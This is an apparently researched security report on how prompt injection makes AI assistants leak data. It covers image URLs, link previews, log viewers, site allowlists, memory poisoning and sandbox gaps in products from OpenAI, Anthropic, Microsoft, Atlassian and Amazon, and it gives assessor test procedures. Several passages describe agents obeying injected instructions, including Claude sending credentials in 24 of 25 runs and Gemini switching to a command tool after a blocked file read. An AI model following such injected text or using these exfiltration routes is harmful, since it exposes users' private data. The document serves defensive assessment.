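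Rehberger's concern was justified. In 2024 OpenAI shipped a macOS app without the check, and he found the same gap on Android. He sent OpenAI a full demonstration in June 2024. By then, ChatGPT's new memory feature could make the leak continue into later conversations. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Mac users got the protection about nine months after web users and 17 months after the first report. Rehberger's timeline gives no date for a fix on iOS or Android.

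This is close to a natural experiment, because the apps belonged to the same service and for several months the web app checked addresses while others didn't. Testing the model through the programming interface could not have detected the difference. The comparison wasn't controlled, since one researcher did most of the testing and the apps may have given the model slightly different instructions. But those instructions matter little here, because the check runs only after the model has written the address.

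The web app was only partly protected. When Rehberger first tried the check, it allowed 9 of 36 addresses on his own server, and he couldn't tell why it allowed some and refused others. So the chance that the client turns a harmful output into an effect, the last factor in the earlier expression, stayed near 1 in the iPhone app and fell in the web app, but not to zero. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

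Anthropic had a similar problem in the Claude app for iOS. In December 2024, Willison (2024) quoted Rehberger's announcement that the company had fixed a data leak, again caused by displaying images from addresses that a prompt injection could influence. The short announcement doesn't compare the app with Claude on the web, so it can't count as a second experiment. But Rehberger remarked that the weakness often exists in mobile apps as well, so OpenAI's delay may not be an isolated case.

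### Link previews in messaging apps

A developer who puts an agent into a messaging app also gets the app's link previews, perhaps without thinking about them. In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor published a test that uses a website to record preview requests and any data they contain. Someone with an agent in a messaging app can have the agent post a link to the site, then check whether a request arrived without anyone clicking the link.

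PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people often control through messaging apps, was exposed by default in Telegram. When Telegram previews were turned off in OpenClaw's settings, the test site no longer received the data. This is stronger evidence about the client than most comparisons between products, because only one setting changed while the agent and messaging app stayed the same.

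PromptArmor also collects results for other pairs of agents and apps. Users can identify the agent behind a recorded request or report that their agent produced no preview. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (a Microsoft tool for building agents) and Slack with certain bots among the exposed combinations.

The counts come from volunteers, so they can't be used as failure rates. A popular pair will collect more reports than an obscure one even if both always load previews, and a pair with no reports may be untested. If the reports on a pair conflict, its users may have different settings. A company that wants to know about its own bot will learn more from running the test once than from the ranking.

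Apostol puts most of the responsibility on the messaging platforms, while PromptArmor divides it between platforms and agent developers. PromptArmor wants platforms to offer preview settings, ideally for each chat or channel, and developers to use them or let users choose. That division makes sense, because an agent's developer can't switch off a preview if the platform has no setting for it, and a platform can't easily tell which bots have access to private data.

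### Output that appears somewhere else

The model's output doesn't always stay in the app where the user asked for it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how data could leak even though the app handled a malicious answer correctly. PromptArmor built a mock banking tool that checks customers' identities, with an assistant that used OpenAI's API. One of the tool's six data sources contained a prompt injection. The assistant produced an answer with a harmful image address, but a second model flagged and blocked the answer, so the user never saw it.

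OpenAI keeps a log of such conversations for the developer, and its log viewer displayed images. When a developer opened the flagged conversation to investigate, the viewer requested the image and sent the customer's data to the attacker's server. Other defences inside the app, such as removing images from answers or showing them as plain text, wouldn't have helped, because the log would still have held the original answer.

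In this case, good safety practice leads to the leak. Developers rarely read ordinary conversations in full, but they do open the ones that a filter or an unhappy user has flagged, and those are the most likely to contain an attack. The request then comes from the browser of someone on the vendor's staff, which a test of the customer's app would not cover.

PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's tools for building and previewing assistants, including a starter app that developers can build on. In November 2025 it reported the weakness in the log viewer through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, and answered several rounds of questions. Bugcrowd closed the report in December as not applicable. After PromptArmor published its account, OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability and said it hadn't seen the original report. It reopened the case on 22 January 2026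 and was working on a fix.

By then ChatGPT had had some form of address check for two years. A company can have a good defence and still not use it everywhere. Embrace The Red lists this as the last remaining risk in its review of OpenAI's newer design. Rehberger has seen this problem in his own security work, where not every developer hears about a protection that colleagues have built.

An email inbox can leak data in the same way as the log viewer. Microsoft promised in its documentation that Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, would ask permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent didn't ask before messaging its own user. These messages could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened them. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, noted in May 2026 that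 the leaked data could include OneDrive links that let the attacker download files without signing in. PromptArmor described this as a risk in the system's design, not a specific bug.

### Lists of permitted sites

A simple defence is to load images and pages only from sites on an approved list. A browser can enforce this, but how well it works depends on what anyone can do on the approved sites.

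In January 2026, Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, fixed a leak of this kind. Its policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms run by outsiders, and a form can store the data sent to it. One malicious email could expose the contents of dozens of others, including financial and medical ones. Salesforce had a different problem in September 2025, when its list of allowed domains for Agentforce still included one whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received data about sales leads. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the links its agent may produce.

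Both lists presumably looked reasonable to the people who wrote them. If an assessor had asked only whether each product had an approved list, both companies could truthfully have said yes. Willison noted in November 2025 that the browser's default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity even included a public service for recording web requests. Google's page on the product listed such leaks as known issues that the company was working to fix.

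A list can also differ between applications that include the same assistant. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Microsoft's Copilot had different image policies in its business chat, SharePoint Online and Excel Online, and that they were often rather permissive. Rehberger concludes that the policy is not a reliable security boundary in Copilot. A company that uses all three applications can't check one and assume the others match.

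OpenAI gives two further reasons not to rely on a list of approved sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first site can miss the final destination. Strict lists also block many harmless pages, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. Such a list makes a general assistant much less useful, because its users may ask about any site, but a bot that only answers questions from a company's own manuals may lose no usefulness with a list of one site.

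### OpenAI's rule on public addresses

OpenAI's newer rule, which it explained in January 2026, is based on the exact address rather than the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address.

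The check works because if an address was already on the public web, independently of the conversation, the model can't have just written the user's secrets into it. An address with a user's bank balance at the end will normally be new, so it fails the check even on a well-known site. The user may then get a warning that the link is unverified and could include information from the conversation. According to Embrace The Red, if the user types an address, ChatGPT also treats it as safe for that chat.

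This is a better question than whether a site seems trustworthy, but answering it doesn't guarantee complete safety. OpenAI aims only to prevent an address from quietly leaking data specific to the user. It doesn't promise that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. Rehberger considers the change a significant improvement, but both he and OpenAI's technical paper acknowledge that small amounts of information can still leak. He suggests that further limits on repeated requests would make this harder.

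The rule's main drawback is that new or private pages, such as a colleague's shared document, a personal booking page or an article published a few minutes ago, may not be in the index, so the agent has to look elsewhere or interrupt the user. OpenAI objects to strict lists because false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, and that objection applies to its own rule too, though presumably less often. Most testers in the earlier test of Claude Code approved a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason not to count the warning as a block. It would be useful to know how many ChatGPT users open the link after seeing the warning.

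### The rule for Claude's fetch tool

Anthropic checks addresses against the conversation. Claude can open an address only if the user provided it or it appeared in certain tool results, including web search results. Software enforces this rule, so a prompt injection can't make the tool open an address that Claude has composed to include new data.

How well the rule works depends on what counts as provided by the user. Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications insert outside text into the user's message. If an app pastes in an incoming email, the tool can't distinguish the sender's links from the user's. The same rule therefore gives more protection in a chat where people type their own messages than in a product that assembles messages automatically.

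The gap described earlier, which Ayush Paul reported on 9 July 2026, came from another part of the rule. Claude could also open links in pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could influence which addresses Claude could open. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said it had already found the problem internally.

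The permission behind the gap was already public in September 2025, when Willison quoted Anthropic's documentation listing earlier fetch results among the allowed sources. He also found that the consumer app had the same tool. The documentation warned of a remaining risk and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Claude's chat app combined the tool with stored personal memories and pages from the open web, which seems to conflict with that advice. An assessor who compared the documentation with the app could have raised the issue ten months before Paul's report.

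The fix stops the tool from following such links, which makes Claude a little less useful. If a page links to a document the user needs, Claude may have to search for it or ask for its address. Developers who use the tool in their own products should also test whether it still follows links there, since Willison describes the gap in the ordinary chat app.

Developers can restrict the tool further by limiting it to certain domains, capping the number of fetches, or switching it off. Anthropic has also added an option that excludes addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools. The older documentation gives no default cap on fetches, so developers who keep the default settings shouldn't assume there is one. A cap of five would still be enough for most questions about a single article, but it would hinder research across dozens of pages. Limiting the domains is a stronger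 restriction, but it is again difficult to choose domains that can't pass data to an outsider.

### Image proxies and switching the feature off

Some services fetch images through a proxy, where the vendor's server requests the picture and passes it to the user's device. Email services have used proxies to hide a reader's device and network address from senders. A proxy doesn't protect data inside the image's URL, because it has to request that URL to get the picture. It can even weaken an approved list if the proxy is on the list. In EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers got data past the image policy through permitted Microsoft services that fetch outside URLs, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

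A proxy is still useful because the vendor can use it to refuse suspicious addresses for every client at once. It adds some delay and running costs, and the vendor's logs may store the data that the addresses contained. When a vendor mentions a proxy as a protection, it is worth finding out which addresses the proxy refuses to fetch.

Switching automatic loading off is simpler. A client can show an image's address as text or omit the image entirely, and a bot can send messages without previews. Willison considers the outgoing route generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, and switching off automatic loading is probably the clearest example. A support bot that links to a help centre loses only a thumbnail and a title, but a shopping assistant without product photos is much worse at its job. The shopping assistant's vendor can host the photos itself and block images from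 all other sources.

Previews also have a small safety benefit, because they show people something about a page before they open it. Turning previews off makes leaks rarer but doesn't stop them, because the user can still click a harmful link. A product that handles medical or financial records may need to remove all unverified links, even though this will sometimes remove a good one.

### What to ask about a client

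How strict an assessor should be depends on what the model can read. If a public chatbot has no memory, files or accounts and its users type nothing private, it may be acceptable for the client to load images from anywhere. If an assistant reads a company's mail, the assessor should expect specific answers to the questions below.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the model's output appear? | Every app, log, preview tool and inbox, with version numbers | The chat window |
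| What loads without a click? | Nothing, or only addresses that pass a stated rule | Only safe content |
| Who makes each request? | The user's device, the messaging service or the vendor, with a protection that works there | We have a firewall |
| Where does the rule apply? | On a server that no client can bypass, or in each named app and version | We fixed it in the web app |
| Who can put data on the permitted sites, or read it there? | Only the vendor or the customer, with a date for the last review | They are all well-known sites |
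| What happens to an address that fails? | The client drops it, or warns the user, with figures on how many continue | The user decides |

A vendor may also answer that its model resists prompt injection. That is relevant to how often a harmful address appears, but it doesn't answer any of these questions.

The assessor can check most of the answers with a harmless link to a server they control, as in PromptArmor's test. They place the link in a model reply in each app, open the conversation wherever staff might review it, and check the server's log for requests that arrive without anyone clicking the link. The link doesn't need to contain private data. The log will often show who made the request, since preview software such as Slack's identifies itself.

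If a client loads no outside images, one blocked test image is convincing evidence, because the result doesn't depend on the address. One blocked image is much less convincing when the client checks addresses against a rule the vendor keeps secret. OpenAI's first version of such a check allowed 9 of the 36 addresses that Rehberger tried. A tester who picked three of those 36 at random would have had a 41% chance of seeing all three blocked (27/36 × 26/35 × 25/34), and might have reported that the check worked. When the rule is secret, the assessor should either try many varied addresses or ask the vendor to explain the rule.

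The result applies only to the version and settings of the app that the assessor tested. A new client needs its own test before people use it with private data, even if the vendor describes it as the same product. Someone who confirmed ChatGPT's check on the web in December 2023 would have had no evidence about the later Mac app, where a single test image would have shown that the check was missing.

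## Checking what a client remembers between conversations

The leak in ChatGPT's Mac app could continue into later conversations because ChatGPT has a memory. An assessor who tests a client one conversation at a time can't detect such effects.

### How product memory works

A product remembers things by storing text outside the model and adding some of it to the model's input in later conversations. This leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas training changes it for everyone who uses it. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train models on a personal account's chats and remembered information if the user leaves the model-improvement setting on.

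ChatGPT's saved memories are short facts, such as that the user is vegetarian. Its chat history is the record of past conversations, from which it can take relevant details. The difference matters most for deletion, because a fact can remain in a saved memory after the user deletes the chat it came from, or in the chat after they delete only the saved memory. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

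At first, in April 2024, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since April 2025 a background process has also compiled memories from many chats. The June 2026 version relies on this process much more and shows the user a summary. An assessor in 2024 could read the whole list of saved memories, but the summary may leave out something that affects the answers.

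Products also differ in what writes the memories. In some, the model calls a memory tool. In others, a separate program called a memory manager processes the conversation and selects what to keep. In OpenClaw, the agent edits the plain text files that store its memory. In all three designs, the text that leads to a new memory may come from a web page or document instead of the user.

Businesses have already tried to take advantage of this. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make assistants remember a company, often as a trusted source. The companies put the prompts in links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The count is of attempts, whose success varied by assistant and over time.

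A product can add every stored memory to each new conversation, search for memories similar to the user's request, or have another model choose which ones to add. The method affects how often a bad memory causes trouble and how much private data a leak can expose.

### Three disclosures

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The next month he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made the Mac app send his server everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations. Embrace The Red stresses that the September 2024 fix only stopped the app from sending this data out. Web pages and documents could still write memories.

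OpenAI's classification is hard to defend in hindsight because the severity of a false memory depended on the client as well as the model. A false memory could cause a continuous leak in a client that loaded any image, but mostly wrong answers in a client that blocked images.

Memory also increases what an attacker can steal in a single conversation. In 2025 Rehberger found that ChatGPT put recent conversations and memories into the system prompt, where a hostile document could reach them. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how one malicious PDF could make ChatGPT send this material out in an image URL. ChatGPT's URL check did not block the request because it allowed a domain where outsiders can rent storage and read the access logs. Rehberger had reported this gap and others in October 2024, and when he published, OpenAI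 had not answered his recent questions about a fix. The amount of data such a leak exposes depends on how much history the product adds to the prompt.

In December 2025, the data security company Varonis reported three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, together called CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that a single click on a link could send out data from connected accounts, including the text of emails. Separately, a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise could plant instructions in its memory. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 18 August 2026, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited them. They are listed as CVE-2026-24301, with a CVSS score of 8.8, which counts as high, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

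The planted memories reportedly outlasted a password change, the end of all sessions and the re-enrolment of the device. This is expected, because the memory belongs to the account and users would be annoyed if a new password erased their preferences. A company's usual response to a compromised account would therefore leave the attacker's instructions in place. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers, so users had nothing to install. But a fix that stops new bad memories doesn't necessarily remove old ones, and the United Nations University's article *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* advises users to review Copilot's memory every month.

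Rehberger had reported in October 2025 that an uploaded file could plant memories in the same product, and Microsoft told him it had fixed this on 6 December. Varonis reported the web page route the same month. Embrace The Red suggests the earlier fix probably consisted of better filtering and guardrails. If so, seeing Copilot block one document would have been weak evidence that other sources couldn't plant memories.

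### Why an empty memory hides the problem

Many safety tests start every case with an empty memory so that one case can't affect the next. This is sensible for comparing models, but it removes both of the risks above from the test. When a document plants a memory, the client may still give a good summary, and the test ends before the harm occurs. A separate test of a later conversation also finds nothing, because the planted memory is gone. If the account has no history, a successful leak will seem to expose very little.

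*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether the system stores a false memory, whether it retrieves that memory later, and whether the model then acts on it. The storage test used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory that the document tried to plant. The results below are for the 500 pairs about the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's conversational behaviour.

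| Model | Stored when the model writes memories | Stored when a separate manager writes them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% |

Every model did better with the separate manager. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system later retrieved 91% of the false memories on related requests, and the model acted on 69% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a lasting effect in about 40% of cases when Claude writes its own memories (0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69) and about 9% when the manager writes them. These estimates are rough because the researchers tested the stages on different samples, but they differ more than fourfold for the same model.

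The rest of the setup mattered too. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory under OpenAI-style instructions and tools, and fewer under those modelled on Claude or Gemini. But Claude largely resisted false memories about actions even in more permissive setups, probably in part because of its training.

The system retrieved false preferences and beliefs 90% to 95% of the time when the later request was related to them, but only 3% to 8% of the time when it was on another subject. A tester who plants a false memory about travel and then asks about cooking will probably find nothing wrong.

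Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked, so these aren't failure rates, but they show that the problem exists outside the laboratory.

A planted memory can be hard to notice even when it changes an agent's output. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a note telling it to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The note is then removed, and in a new session the user asks for a routine summary. The agent produces a complete, tidy document that names the wrong company as the recipient.

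They ran 288 cases of this kind three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, for 3,456 runs. When a rule from outside content had entered memory, the agent followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In 56% of those sessions, averaged over the four combinations, it followed the rule, finished the task and did nothing that looked odd. A company that measures only whether its agent completes tasks would count that 56% as successes.

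Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the rate by about 1 point in OpenClaw and 3 points in Claude Code, while switching between the two agents changed it by 12.5 points with GPT-5 and 17 with Gemini. The agents differed in their tools as well as in what they carried over between sessions, so memory alone may not explain the gap. The test also favored the attacker, because the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

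In a smaller experiment with Claude Code, the share of stored rules that GPT-5 followed fell only from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions. In a few cases the agent ignored a rule at first and followed it later, so one follow-up session without problems doesn't prove that the memory is harmless.

### Harm without an attacker

Memory can cause harm even if every input is harmless. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

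Such mistakes can accumulate over time for reasons other than memory. When the researchers ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated with memory on and off, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They also ran every request with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored in memory.

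Across eight memory designs, violations generally rose as the memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% on the two synthetic office datasets, while one that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These tests used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so ordinary users would see much lower rates. The upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests.

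A second experiment used two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with 20 developer tasks that could expose passwords. The researchers kept the risky note in memory the same and varied only the amount of routine material around it. With the most material, GPT-5.4 exposed a password in 10% of tasks on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. This difference between platforms is equivalent to two tasks against six and could easily be chance. However, exposure rose with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and none of the agents warned the user.

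### Protections and their costs

Asking the user before saving a memory is the most obvious protection. Rehberger thinks automatic saving is fine when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and that otherwise a chatbot should only suggest a memory. This would stop the chatbot from saving memories without the user's knowledge, but a false preference can look ordinary, so users may well approve it. Asking also works poorly when a client compiles memories in the background, because the user may not be there to answer.

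Filters have trouble for the same reason. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that a planted memory may contain only a plausible fact or policy, with no command. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections blocked none of 360 poisoned memories.

Stricter instructions to the model work better for some models than others. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, one set of instructions cut the rate of storing false preferences and beliefs to zero for Claude and Gemini, and to 6.2% for Kimi. When the attacker adapted to the instructions, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. The models still saved memories when users asked, so the instructions had little downside. A vendor that changes models would have to test the instructions again.

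A record of where each memory came from makes a bad memory much easier to find. ChatGPT can list the sources that contributed to an answer, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot had memory on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to it left no entries in the audit log. Summaries can also make a memory's source harder to trace. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a system merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range and then promised a third employee £20,000, although no single email contained that promise.

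A product can also use a memory's origin to decide how far to trust it. *Utility Under Attack* found this hard to tune. Ranking memories by origin made no measurable difference to the attack at the original settings, but a strong preference for trusted sources could exclude useful memories from other sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a memory from an untrusted source should guide an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. This would be tedious for restaurant preferences but reasonable for a supplier's new bank details, because a careful accounts department would check those anyway.

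Separate memories limit the damage. ChatGPT's project-only memory prevents chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. A lawyer could use this to keep clients' information apart, but would have to repeat standing preferences in each project. A bad document can still affect later chats in the same project.

To remove a fact from ChatGPT, users may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any stored file that contains it, and disconnect the app it came from. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Clearing everything is simpler, but it also removes useful memories and evidence that an investigator might need.

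Some products may be better off without memory. A bot that answers questions about opening hours has little reason to remember anyone, though a tutor is worse if it forgets a pupil's weak points. A defence that blocks every memory would get a perfect score in a test that counts only attacks, so *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) includes a condition with no memory and also counts failures to use a suitable preference. A vendor should be able to show a similar comparison for its own users.

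### A test across several sessions

An assessor can run the following test with a new account, invented personal details and a harmless false preference, such as liking a made-up brand.

| Session | What the assessor does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gives the client some invented details and ordinary tasks, then a fixed set of requests | The stored memories and the answers |
| Untrusted content | Has the client summarise a document that contains the false preference | Whether the client asks before saving, what it saves and what origin it shows |
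| Next conversation | Repeats the fixed requests without the document | Any change in the answers |
| After a week of normal use | Repeats them again | Whether the effect has faded, remained or appeared late |
| After deletion | Removes the false preference and its sources, then repeats the requests | Any effect that remains |

Some requests should be closely related to the false preference and some unrelated. The assessor also needs two comparison accounts, one given the same document without the false preference and the other given the original document with memory off. Without these accounts, the assessor could easily mistake ordinary variation between answers for an effect of memory.

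Sending the fixed requests can change what the product remembers. In ChatGPT, the assessor can avoid this by using temporary chats, which can use existing memories but don't create or update any. The assessor should still send a few requests through a normal chat, in case the two kinds of chat behave differently.

The later sessions are worth running even if the memory page shows no sign of the planted preference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with web pages, the agent followed the planted preference in 12 cases where their check had found no complete rule in memory. The assessor should also repeat the whole sequence, because even if 20 independent runs show no lasting effect, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

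To estimate how much a leak could expose, the assessor can mention a different invented fact in each of several conversations, weeks apart, and then ask about the facts in a new conversation. A leak could reach at least as far back as the oldest fact the client recalls. ChatGPT can take time to apply deletions, so if a deleted fact still comes back the next day, the assessor should ask again after a month before concluding that deletion failed.

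## Checking access to files, code and connected accounts

A planted memory causes harm in later conversations, but if a client lets the model run commands or use someone's email, harm can occur within a single reply. Several of the worst failures in such products involved limits that looked sound on a settings page, so an assessor has to find out what enforces each limit.

### How a client gives a model power to act

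A model can only request an operation, so every limit on what it can do is a limit on the software that carries out the request. File permissions determine which folders that software may read or change. A command tool allows much more, because one command can read or delete a file, install a program or contact a server. Many clients therefore run commands in a sandbox, an environment with its own limits on files and network traffic. A list of allowed sites often determines which outside addresses the sandbox can contact.

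Connected accounts give the model access to data outside the user's computer. ChatGPT users can link Gmail, Outlook, Teams, Jira, GitHub and Google Drive in a few clicks, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Each connection supplies private data and often text from strangers, since anyone can send an email. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a connector can pass a security review and still bring in a hostile document. If another company hosts the connector, that company can change how the connector works after the review.

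Finally, a client can pause and ask the user to approve an action. This limit depends on a person's judgement every time.

A limit on one tool does little if another tool can do the same thing. Google's coding tool Antigravity refuses by default to open files on a project's ignore list, where developers commonly put files that contain passwords. In November 2025 PromptArmor showed that the rule didn't cover the command tool, so a prompt injection could still get the model to collect credentials. The browser's default site list, described earlier, allowed the credentials to be sent out. Willison noted that the model, Gemini, tried a command on its own after the file tool failed. A less capable model might not have done so, and a tester might then have concluded that the rule worked.

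Google already listed such leaks as known issues, so it paid no bounties for reports of them. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. This caps the loss even if every other protection fails.

### Claude in three products

In May 2026, Anthropic explained how it confines Claude in its web chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work and is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

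| Product | Where commands run | What they can reach | Who judges risky commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the web | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | Nobody needs to |
| Claude Code | The user's own computer | The user's files and network, within any sandbox | The user or auto mode |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user chooses | Nobody needs to |

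A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If Claude ran a command that deleted every file it could access, it would delete some temporary files in the web chat, or the chosen folder in Cowork. In Claude Code without a sandbox, it could delete much more if the user approved the command.

Claude Code originally let the model read files freely and asked the user before the model changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder and blocks the network by default, which cut permission prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Users can also turn off all permission prompts. Two colleagues with the same model and the same version of Claude Code may therefore have very different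 protection.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because it didn't expect office workers to judge whether commands were safe. It later moved the software that calls the model outside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond if the machine failed to start. Anthropic thinks this reduces security only minimally because Claude's commands still run inside. However, tools that users install locally now run directly on their computers. If a vendor says its product runs in a virtual machine, the assessor should therefore ask which parts do. The isolation also prevents security teams' software from monitoring activity inside the machine, so they can export logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live.

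These limits on access matter even for a well-behaved model, as an internal exercise in February 2026 showed. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack. The credentials would not have leaked if Claude had been unable to read them or to connect to outside servers.

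Some failures didn't involve the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code could run code from a project's files before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Anthropic fixed this by not running the code until after the user agrees. Claude's safety score, however high, would have been irrelevant because the harmful code ran before the model had received a request.

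### A known weakness in a new product

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that a prompt injection in a document could send the user's files to an attacker. Cowork's virtual machine blocked most network traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs, so Claude could upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account without Cowork asking for approval. PromptArmor demonstrated the leak with Claude Haiku and, in another scenario, with Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections.

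The weakness predates Cowork. According to PromptArmor, Rehberger had found it in the Claude.ai chat, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* also describes it as already known. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the earlier finding to October 2025 but places it in Claude Code. Security Boulevard cites PromptArmor, whose report names the chat, so the chat is the more likely location.

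Cowork was two days old, so a buyer who looked up its past vulnerabilities that week would have found nothing. A search for problems in Claude's code execution environment could have turned up the earlier report. The consequences had also become worse, because the web chat can't open folders on a user's computer, whereas Anthropic was encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops.

By May, Anthropic had added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that session's token, so files can no longer go to another account this way. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Another product with the same weakness would need its own check.

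Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of allowed sites as a "capability grant", because the entry allows everything the site can do, including storing files for strangers. In Anthropic's products, the operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines worked well, but the custom proxy that enforced the list failed. An assessor with limited time should probably start with the parts the vendor built itself.

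### A switch that left a tool on

Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. Administrators can switch off its web search for a whole organisation. In August 2026 PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported that this setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web pages. A prompt injection in an uploaded document could make Rovo use the tool to send out tickets and documents without anyone's approval.

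PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report and assigned a case number, but more than two months later PromptArmor had heard nothing further and Rovo was still vulnerable. The setting may well have stopped searches, as its name suggests, but an administrator would reasonably have assumed that it also stopped Rovo from contacting outside sites.

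The chat history didn't show the leak either. If users reopened the conversation, they saw suggested changes to their tickets. To check such a switch, an assessor needs the list of tools that remain available to the model, or a record of outgoing requests.

### Files that change the agent's own limits

Amazon's coding tool Kiro could leak private data after a user opened a malicious project and sent the agent any message, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). Kiro Powers are add-ons that bundle tools and instructions. Text in the project could lead the agent to put the data into Kiro's configuration, and a normal Kiro feature then sent it out. The security company Mindgard found the flaw and reported it to Amazon on 11 December 2025 (*Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*).

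The affected version was 0.7.45 on Windows, and ClawBeat's summary (2026) lists 0.8.140 as the fixed version. Security Arsenal's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection via Kiro Powers* (2026) notes that the flaw still had no CVE number when the details became public in August 2026. A company that finds outdated software by matching CVE numbers would have missed the flaw unless it also checked Kiro's version directly.

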